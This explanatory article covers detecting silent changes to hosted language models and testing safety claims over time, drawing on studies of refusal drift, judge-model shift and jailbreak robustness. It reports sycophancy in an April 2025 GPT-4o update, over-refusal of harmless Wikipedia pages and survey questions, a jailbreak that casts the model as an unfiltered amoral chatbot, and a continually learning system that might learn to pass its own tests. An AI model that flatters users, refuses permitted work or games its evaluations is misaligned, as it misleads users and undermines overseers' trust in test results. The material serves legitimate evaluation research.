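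*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a procedure for reviewing updates in which the test suite is frozen and the tester must declare the judge policy. The procedure compares the old and new systems case by case, so that the return of old failures is visible even when the overall score improves. It then recommends releasing the update, blocking it or escalating the decision. Freezing the suite and declaring the judge policy make it harder to mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, though the judge can still be wrong.

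The rest of the test software needs the same care. A new release may change the wording around each prompt, the number of retries or the way the software reads the judge's verdict. The version of the provider's interface can also matter. A script that sets the temperature to zero gets an error from the newest version of Anthropic's interface, while earlier versions still accept the setting for some older models. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi et al., 2026) lists a missing model version among nine common flaws in software that uses language models, so test scripts probably often have it too.

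Testers who rely on a provider's evaluation service can lose the software. OpenAI gave almost six months' notice that it would shut down its Evals platform, including the graders that scored users' tests, on November 30, 2026. Testers could rebuild a test elsewhere if they had kept the prompts, replies, scoring rules and judge's instructions, but not if they had saved only the final percentages.

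## Detecting silent updates and deciding when to test again

Pinning a version doesn't stop the bakery's supplier from changing the filters or servers around the model, and the owner may never hear about it. Rerunning her whole test set every day would cost too much, but she could run a small check often and repeat the safety tests when its results suggest that something has changed.

### Tracking the probabilities behind one word

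A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking a token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to detect changes to the model.

The tester sends a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. She repeats this many times, because the numbers vary a little even when the model is fixed. A server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and successive requests may go to different machines. Later she collects a second set of readings and calculates:

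S = average over all tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.9, −1.2 and −2.0 in January, and −0.7, −1.5 and −2.0 in June. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so their average, S, is about 0.17. The tester can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this. She pools the January and June readings, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If she does this 1,000 times and only three splits give 0.17 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

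To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them slightly further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by how often it would rate an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training. A 100-question algebra quiz scored 0.878, a difference within the margin of error. But at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $332 with the quiz and $0.14 with log probabilities.

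They then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed. The monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, it flagged a change only when S was above 1, meaning that token probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so it probably missed many smaller changes.

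The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Methods that need only text

Model equality testing works with ordinary replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about 10 times each. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token:

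distance = average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies

If the system hasn't changed, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance between the two sets of replies is close to zero. The old replies can come from an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, from a copy that the tester runs. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision, but the chance was much lower when the loss of precision was slight. In summer 2024, it detected differences from Meta's released weights at 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models.

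The test also detected a model that Gao and colleagues had trained further on computer code, although the test passages came from Wikipedia, so retraining a model to refuse more requests would probably be detectable from harmless text too. But the changes have to be fairly large, and the method scored only 0.670 on the subtly altered models that log-probability tracking detected well. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one reply per prompt from the provider and about 100 from a copy run by the tester. It can't be used on closed models because the tester can't run a copy of them.

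*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn more from each reply by choosing prompts carefully. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the model switches between them, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The tester finds these prompts by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

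Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, but about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. This method scored 0.9 on altered models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

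This method may not work on the systems that safety testers most want to check. It depends on a very low temperature, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun to withdraw that setting. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token.

Repeated refusal probes measure something closer to what a safety tester wants to know. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and searches the replies for phrases that indicate a refusal. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% (two pages). GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later.

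AI Watchman sends each request only once per round, so Dai and colleagues repeated four of them 100 times each on GPT-4.1. In 88 of the 100 runs, the model openly refused to repeat the page "Abortion", and in the other 12 it avoided the task less openly. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page about anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the regular checks had recorded no refusal for that page. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was reliably refusing the two abortion-related pages by then, but nobody had run the same test before the rise, so they can't show how much had changed. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals "likely" increased.

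The refusal rate can also mix different behaviours. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason. Because the Wikipedia pages are harmless, AI Watchman mostly measures excessive caution, and its results could stay the same even if a model became much easier to jailbreak.

| Method | What it needs from the provider | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for the first token | Changed filters, and changes that affect only later parts of a reply |
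| Prompts with tied answers | Text, a very low temperature and a visible first token | The same changes |
| Model equality testing | Text | The same filter changes, and small changes to the model |
| Refusal probes | Text | Changes on other topics, and harmful answers that contain no refusal |

### Counting changed outcomes

A tester who has a fixed set of requests can also compare two versions directly. She sorts each reply into a type, such as a refusal, an answer or an error, and calculates:

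drift = number of requests whose outcome type differs between versions ÷ total number of requests

Suppose the bakery's owner sends 1,000 requests to the January and June versions of her chatbot, and 60 outcomes (6%) differ. If two runs of the January version differ on 50 requests (5%), ordinary variation explains most of that drift. The remaining percentage point has a margin of error of about two points, so the chatbot may not have changed at all. She would need about 4,000 requests to distinguish a one-point difference from chance. A 5% difference between runs of the same version is realistic, since Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a slightly higher rate.

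The same-version rerun also helps to interpret the result. Suppose there are only two outcome types, and the chatbot refuses a given request with probability *p* in January and *q* in June. Two January runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two June runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A January run and a June run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-version rates from the last one leaves:

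excess drift = average of (*p* − *q*)²

An excess of one percentage point could mean that the model went from always refusing 1% of requests to always complying with them, or that its probability of refusing shifted by 10 percentage points on every request. The first could be a new gap in the model's safeguards, while the second would be a general change in caution. The tester can tell them apart by repeating each request several times.

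The tester has to run the control before the model changes, because the old version may be unavailable afterwards. Two runs an hour apart may understate ordinary variation if the servers behave differently at busy times, so spreading the control runs over several days is better.

The statistic doesn't show the direction of a change. Sixty changed outcomes could be 60 refusals that became answers, or 30 changes each way, which would leave the refusal rate unchanged. The tester should therefore publish how many outcomes changed from each type to each other type. Even then, she may miss a model that answers the same harmful requests in more detail than before.

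### Why a change in the system may not be a change in safety

A sensitive monitor often reacts to changes unrelated to safety. New hardware can shift the log probabilities slightly. On one endpoint that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

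A monitor can also miss an important change. If the supplier removes a filter that blocked questions about secret ingredients, the model's reply to the letter "x" will probably stay the same. The attack success rate could then rise from 4% to 40% without triggering an alarm.

Small sets of probes are also likely to miss faults that affect few requests. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, ten probes have a 90% chance of missing it, and the tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance of catching it. If a monitor detects no change, the tester therefore has good evidence that the model is the same, but only weak evidence that it is still as safe as before.

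### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

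OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

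A test set of harmful requests would probably have missed this problem too, even with the most recent attacks. To detect sycophancy, a test set needs cases where an ordinary user proposes something unwise and the model should disagree.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Testing each change separately couldn't have ruled out a problem caused by the combination, just as testing safeguards one at a time doesn't reliably predict their combined effect.

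Frequent testing of ChatGPT might have detected the new model, but testing every two weeks could have missed the whole episode. OpenAI changed the model, then the system prompt, and then the model again, giving users three different systems within about five days. The company admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

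### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A few months later, some users noticed that Claude's answers had gotten worse. According to the incident log *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect in the last week. A second bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

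Anthropic's full account described three bugs. InfoQ (2025) reports that they arose in the infrastructure, request routing and the software that compiles the model for its hardware, and that heavy demand caused none of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that the routing errors affected up to 16% of requests and that another fault inserted stray foreign characters into replies.

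The first bug was active for about four weeks before Anthropic opened an incident, so its routine tests evidently hadn't clearly revealed a problem. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. Users had some advantages over a fixed test, because they sent far more requests and knew what good answers to their own questions looked like.

Anthropic described these as quality problems and didn't say whether they affected safety, but they could have distorted the results of a safety test. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10%, but a fault garbles 16% of its replies and the judge scores those as safe. The measured rate would be 8.4%, and the model would seem less safe once the provider fixed the fault. Anyone who tested an affected model during those weeks should rerun the test or note the fault beside the result.

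In April 2026, Anthropic resolved more problems in Claude Code, its coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the products and says that the programming interface was unaffected. A monitor on that interface would correctly have found no change, even though people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

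### When a change makes an earlier result out of date

An earlier test result remains true of the system that produced it, but the tester has to decide whether it also applies to the current system. That depends on what changed and what the result measured.

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Every test |
| A filter | Tests that ran with that filter on, but not those with all filters off |
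| The system prompt, tools or routing | Every test that used them |
| The judge | Nothing on the model, but the new judge should rescore the saved replies |
| Something unknown | A random sample of cases, and then every test if the results differ |

When the tester doesn't know what changed, they should add some attacks that work about half the time. Like the prompts with tied answers, these attacks are more likely to reveal a small change than attacks that always fail. Their results also vary more from run to run, so each attack needs several attempts before and after the change.

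Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would make providers responsible for much of this work. Under the capability trigger, a provider must repeat its full safety evaluation when a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed safety test or gives a model a new dangerous ability. Under the drift trigger, it must update its documentation when replies to a large set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern. Under the component trigger, it must disclose by a deadline any change it makes to a system prompt, filter, tool or other part of the served system.

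The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows what it changed and needs no statistical test. It would also cover changes that don't alter the weights. In their log-probability paper, Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. The capability trigger is harder, because the provider can't know whether refusals have changed until it runs at least some of the tests. A reasonable solution would be to require a short safety test after every component change and a full evaluation if the short test's results change.

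European rules are less precise. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU's AI Act sets documentation, transparency and monitoring duties for general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice adds measures on documenting and monitoring models and reporting updates. But these frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider has to disclose a change or test again. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt or switching off a filter takes almost no computing power, so such a threshold would miss changes that could greatly affect safety.

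### Release gates and audit records

Chishti and colleagues propose that a company building on someone else's model write down what the model must do, group its tests by type of risk and review any update that misses a threshold. Their example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting every time and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) similarly treat severe harms as fixed limits that no gain elsewhere can offset.

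A model can fail such thresholds by chance. One that truly passes 97% of database tests would miss the 95% threshold on about 18% of runs of 100 tests. If the company runs the gate every week, the gate will stop an unchanged model roughly nine times a year. Lowering the threshold would let more bad updates through, so it is better to run more tests or repeat them after a failure. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

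In their own small trial, they ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each, on several Claude models. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they say suggests a silent change to the infrastructure. Ordinary variation seems at least as likely, since they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another.

A gate also works only if the company can refuse the update. If the provider changes a filter behind a pinned model, the company can't keep the old system, though it can rewrite its prompts, add its own filter or switch to a fallback model.

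Researchers have a related problem, because readers may try to repeat a result long after the system has changed. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that the ICML conference require a drift-audit record for papers whose main claims depend on hosted models. The record would contain machine-readable details of the tested system, a few probes with expected results (such as a request that the model should refuse), and a script for rerunning them.

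If a reader gets a different attack success rate a year later, the script could quickly show whether the system had changed in an obvious way. Safety papers should also report the disagreement rate between two runs of the original version, because readers can't measure it later. A small set of probes could still miss a changed filter, and the script won't help once the provider has withdrawn the model.

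### Gaming, cost and systems that keep learning

If a provider knows which prompts trigger a review, it can keep its answers to those prompts stable while the rest of the system changes. For example, it might recognise the letter "x" and return stored probabilities. Testers can defend against this fairly well by choosing their own prompts and replacing them regularly, because Chauvin and colleagues found that 16 different prompts detected changes almost equally well. Safety tests are harder to protect, since good attacks take much more work to write. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders private ones, but they don't expect this to eliminate gaming.

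A provider could also split a large update into steps that each stay below the threshold. Suppose the rule requires new tests when the bakery chatbot's failure rate rises by more than one percentage point, and the rate rises by half a point every week. If the owner compares each week's rate with the previous week's, she never retests, even though the rate goes from 4% to 14% in 20 weeks. If she compares it with the rate at the last full evaluation, she retests in the third week. The hourly log-probability monitor compared each day with the day before, so it could also miss gradual changes. Comparing each day with the original readings would solve this.

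Cost is a weaker objection to frequent checks than it used to be. One earlier project ran an ordinary benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The log-probability monitor found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a tester who reran a full safety test after each alarm would do so about once a year for a typical endpoint. A more sensitive monitor would raise more alarms. Providers face higher costs, for disclosure and new evaluations, and will probably resist strict thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report or re-evaluate certain changes.

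Systems that learn continually would be much harder to cover with a retesting rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Users sometimes object to its refusals, many of them for honest reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody attacked it or decided to release a new version. A rule that requires new tests after every update would then require constant testing.

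The initiative suggests limiting how far such a system may move from its evaluated state, retesting it automatically if it goes further, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. It also warns that a system that learns from every conversation may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Developers could avoid this by saving a copy each week and testing it with learning switched off. The result would describe only that week's copy, so developers would also have to say how long they expect the result to hold.

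## What a claim of rising or falling safety over time requires

Suppose the bakery's owner wants to tell her customers that the chatbot has become safer. Last year it gave away the secret ingredient in 30% of her test attacks, and this year it does so in 25%. This is a longitudinal safety claim, a claim that a system or model family became safer or less safe between two dates. To get from her two scores to that claim, she needs six premises:

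1. She knows which system produced each score.
2. Both systems faced the same test cases, or she has linked the two sets.
3. A failure means the same thing on both systems.
4. Neither system had more exposure to the cases than the other.
5. The same judge, with the same instructions, scored both sets of replies.
6. The gap is larger than chance would produce.

A false premise doesn't always ruin the claim. It may only narrow it, or bias the result in a direction that she can predict.

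### Which systems produced the scores

Someone could object that the public uses products rather than pinned model snapshots. A parent who asks whether a chatbot app has become safer for teenagers doesn't care about a comparison of two snapshots that only developers can call.

A tester has to record different details for a claim about an app than for a claim about the model behind it. For an app, she can record the name, the date, the type of account and the settings. With these details, a website's owner can say that its chatbot failed less often this June than last June, but not why. To claim that the model itself became safer, the owner also needs the identifiers of the two model snapshots, and providers rarely publish these with their safety results.

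A claim about a whole family of models also requires deciding which sizes to compare. "Gemma has become safer" could refer to two small models, two large ones, or a small old model and a large new one, and these comparisons may give different results.

### The same cases on both systems

Suppose the owner's 30% came from last year's corpus and her 25% from a new one. She can still query last year's chatbot, so she runs both chatbots on both corpora.

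| | Last year's chatbot | This year's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's corpus | 30% | 10% |
| This year's corpus | 45% | 25% |

Both rows show a gain of 20 points. Someone who had only the first and last figures, 30% and 25%, would report a gain of 5 points, because the new attacks are 15 points harder for each chatbot.

The two rows will sometimes show different gains. If this year's chatbot had failed on 43% of the new corpus, the gain there would be only 2 points, and most of the improvement on the old corpus would probably come from patches for those particular attacks. The owner should then publish both rows instead of averaging them. She should also say whether she is reporting the change in percentage points or as a proportion of failures, since a 20-point fall removes two-thirds of the failures when it starts from 30% and 44% of them when it starts from 45%.

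The second row is a valid comparison by itself, as long as she didn't choose the new attacks because they beat last year's chatbot. The old corpus is still useful even if attackers have moved on, because it connects the result to the score she has already published and shows whether old weaknesses have come back.

If the supplier has withdrawn last year's chatbot, she can't get the 45%. She still has the 30% on record and can run the new chatbot on the old corpus, so she can report a fall from 30% to 10% on last year's attacks. But she can't tell whether the gain extends to attacks that the supplier had no chance to patch. The three remaining figures are consistent with last year's chatbot failing on 45% of the new attacks, or on 25%, which would mean no gain on them.

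A third model can help estimate the old chatbot's missing failure rate on the new corpus. If a saved open-weight model fails on 20% of the old corpus and 35% of the new one, the owner could guess that last year's chatbot would also have failed about 15 points more often on the new attacks. This assumes that the new attacks are harder by the same amount for both models, which is often false, so the guess is a poor substitute for testing the old chatbot before it becomes unavailable.

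### A failure has to mean the same thing

Comparing the safety of two models requires evidence that differences in their ability and style don't determine the scores. The test cases don't have to measure exactly the same thing on both models. Strictly speaking, they never do, because two models always differ in ability and style.

Harmless requests provide some of this evidence, because they show whether the new chatbot refuses more of everything. A tester can also vary the format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety depends on whether a model picks from multiple-choice options or answers in its own words, and recommends testing both. If a model improves in one format and gets worse in the other, the results don't show that it has become safer overall.

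### Exposure is rarely equal

This premise is almost impossible to satisfy with an old corpus, because the newer model's developer has had more time to see the cases. The best solution is to test both models on attacks written after both finished training.

When that isn't possible, a claim that safety declined needs less evidence about exposure than a claim that it improved. Extra exposure usually makes the newer model look better, so it can explain a fall in the failure rate but rarely a rise. For example, if this year's chatbot fails on more of last year's attacks, even though the supplier has had a year to train against them, exposure is an unlikely explanation.

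### What happens when the judge changes

A judge can make many mistakes and still get the direction of a change right, provided that its error rates are the same for both systems. From the formula for expected attack success rate:

measured change = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true change

If the judge catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true fall of 20 percentage points in the rate of unsafe replies appears as a fall of 17.

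This no longer works if the tester replaces the judge. Suppose both chatbots actually fail 10% of the time. The judge above would flag 13.5% of replies. A new judge that also catches 90% of unsafe replies but flags only 1% of safe ones would flag 9.9%. The reported failure rate would drop by more than a quarter, although the chatbots are equally safe.

Model judges' scoring can shift between versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models graded the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but on a wider pool the difference was small and could have been zero. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in that wider pool, though it still wrote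 specific comments on each one.

If a judge has become uniformly more lenient, the tester can adjust its scores. If it now ranks replies in a different order, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so she has to rescore the saved replies. If a judge gives nearly everything in a task the same score, it is no use for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge with about 200 calls on already labelled material before relying on it.

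A tester also cannot assume that newer judges are stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that severity shifted in all five of its version comparisons, with no consistent direction even within one provider's models. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. Of 183 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% as worth accepting and Opus 5.5 rated 10%. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings still correlated at 0.73. A shift like this would especially distort an attack success rate, which depends on how many replies fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

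The evidence from safety testing agrees with the evidence from essays and research papers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge model's instructions moved safety scores by as much as 24 percentage points and reversed the order of some mid-ranked models. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that scores from the garak scanner can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. The effect probably differs by topic too, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit violence.

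### Keeping the old judge isn't always the answer

Freezing the judge stops it from changing between tests, but it keeps its old faults and may make different mistakes on a new model's replies. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that the usual checks on judges overlook how much models differ in style and how much attacks distort their replies. A judge that learned to recognise last year's blunt refusals may misread this year's long, partly helpful ones. Its error rates then differ between the two systems, and the formula above fails even though the judge is the same.

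Human labels on a sample of each year's replies would reveal such a difference. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses human labels for continuous monitoring by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Since neither the items nor the labels change, only a change in the judge can move its scores on them. In one test, Li replaced a Gemini judge with a newer version, and the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs. The data came from general quality ratings, not safety tests. The labelled set would also need regular additions from newer models to catch the problem that Schwinn and colleagues describe.

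Even if the judge stays the same, a score depends heavily on which judge the tester picked. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 replies to AILuminate prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the judges' disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The judges' share rises to 73% when it includes differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge's scores. In the paper's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored such sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small.

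Much of the 43.8% cancels out when the same judge scores both systems, because a strict judge is strict with both. But a judge's tendency to treat one system's replies more harshly than another's doesn't cancel out. It can distort a comparison over time, and Messing's method doesn't measure it.

Adding test cases doesn't remove uncertainty about the judge. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But extra judges can't correct an error they all share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges gave credit for appropriate answers at rates 14 to 32 points higher than the stricter of two independent clinicians, on 50 items. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) recommends reporting disagreement between judges alongside the scores, as a measure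 of the test's health.

### Is the gap larger than noise?

If each of the owner's corpora has 200 attacks, the difference between 30% and 25% has a margin of error of about nine points. Her original figures are therefore consistent with a real improvement, no change or a small decline, even before accounting for the differences between the corpora.

Running both systems on the same cases gives a more sensitive test, because only the cases whose outcome changed matter. Call a case fixed if only the old system fails it and broken if only the new system does. Then:

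z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. On last year's corpus, failures fall from 60 to 20. If 45 cases were fixed and 5 broken, z is (45 − 5)/√(45 + 5), or about 5.7. Ordinary variation between runs doesn't invalidate this test, because random changes are equally likely in both directions.

The test is less reliable when someone repeats it every month and announces the first significant result. Li repeatedly applied a standard test to streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them. Testers should choose comparison dates in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

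### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They asked each question plainly, then again inside a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot with no filters, and labelled the responses by hand.

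| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| With the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The study's choice of systems and cases is sound. OpenAI still offered both snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could run the same questions on each. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March versions, only someone who had run the same 100 questions on them beforehand could have made this comparison.

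Both of GPT-4's falls are far too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5's results are much weaker evidence. With the jailbreak, four outcomes changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The rise from 2% to 8% on plain questions is borderline. Its significance depends on how many questions changed in each direction, which anyone can check in the responses Chen and colleagues published.

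The biggest problem is that the jailbreak was already public. It had the most votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, so OpenAI could easily have trained GPT-4 against it. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's update was more robust to jailbreaking attacks than GPT-3.5's, but testing one attack can't show whether GPT-4 became more robust in general or was only patched against that attack.

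GPT-4 had also become more reluctant to answer harmless questions. On a public opinion survey, the share it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Some of its improvement on sensitive questions may therefore have come from a general unwillingness to answer. The results do support the narrower claim that the June snapshot of GPT-4 answered fewer of these 100 sensitive questions than the March snapshot, both when asked directly and when asked with one well-known jailbreak.

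### Two generations and two panels of raters

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same 726 prompts on four models and later on their successors. Half of the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. People rated each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced it. In the first phase, 17 people gave a total of about 16 ratings per reply, and in the second, 12 people gave a total of 12 ratings per reply.

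Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose by 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, while it fell by 7 points for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models. These changes don't match the rates in the paper's main text, which lists GPT-4o at 6.7% on prompts with images and 4.3% on text. GPT-5's rate is about 27%, so the rise from either figure would be more than 20 points. The appendix lists an overall rate of 19% for GPT-4o, which fits a rise of 8 points and agrees with the appendix's counts of individual ratings.

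Readers can also use those counts to move the line between safe and unsafe. The table shows the share of ratings at or above each of two levels of harm.

| Models | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
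| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

GPT-5 looks less safe than GPT-4o if mild ratings count as failures, but safer if they don't. The rating scale describes mild harm as "minor, negligible impact", so the standard that excludes it seems more relevant to most safety decisions. Claude's failure rate rises by both standards, but by much less when mild ratings don't count.

The change of raters adds to the doubt. The appendix lists 29 participants, the sum of the two phases' panels of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody rated replies in both phases. Ford and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for each rater's severity, but without shared raters it has to assume that the two panels were equally severe on average. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, and GPT's apparent decline comes from ratings at that boundary.

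A uniformly harsher second panel can't explain all the changes in ratings, because harm ratings fell for Pixtral and Qwen. But a harsher panel would most affect models with many borderline replies, and GPT-5 seems to have had more of these than GPT-4o. Stock refusals, which leave raters little to disagree about, made up 63% of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4% of GPT-5's. Raters agreed exactly 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-5. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) likewise found that expert raters disagreed by different amounts about different systems.

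If the second panel rated a sample of the first phase's replies, Ford and colleagues could directly measure how differently the two panels rate. Naming the model snapshots tested would also help, since "Claude Sonnet 3.5" refers to more than one. As it stands, the study is good evidence that newer models aren't automatically safer on a fixed set of prompts, but not that OpenAI's models became less safe.

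### Twelve open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 cases and three prompt wordings per benchmark, for a total of 180 evaluations. Because the weights are public, the researchers could pin the exact version of every model and run identical cases on all 12. They used a program instead of a judge model to extract the chosen option from each reply, so changes in a judge model could not affect the scores.

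Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between successive generations, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation with no real change. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines, about as many as would be expected if newer generations did not tend to score higher. On the two safety benchmarks, Yi's scores rose with each generation, while Qwen's fell each time, from 71.3% to 61.7% on one and from 74.2% to 63.7% on the other.

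Some models also grew between generations, but that doesn't explain the drift, because models that stayed the same size still changed by an average of 7.7 points. Fan and colleagues didn't check for contamination, but they point out that having seen the tests would tend to raise a model's scores, so it is hard to explain so many declines that way.

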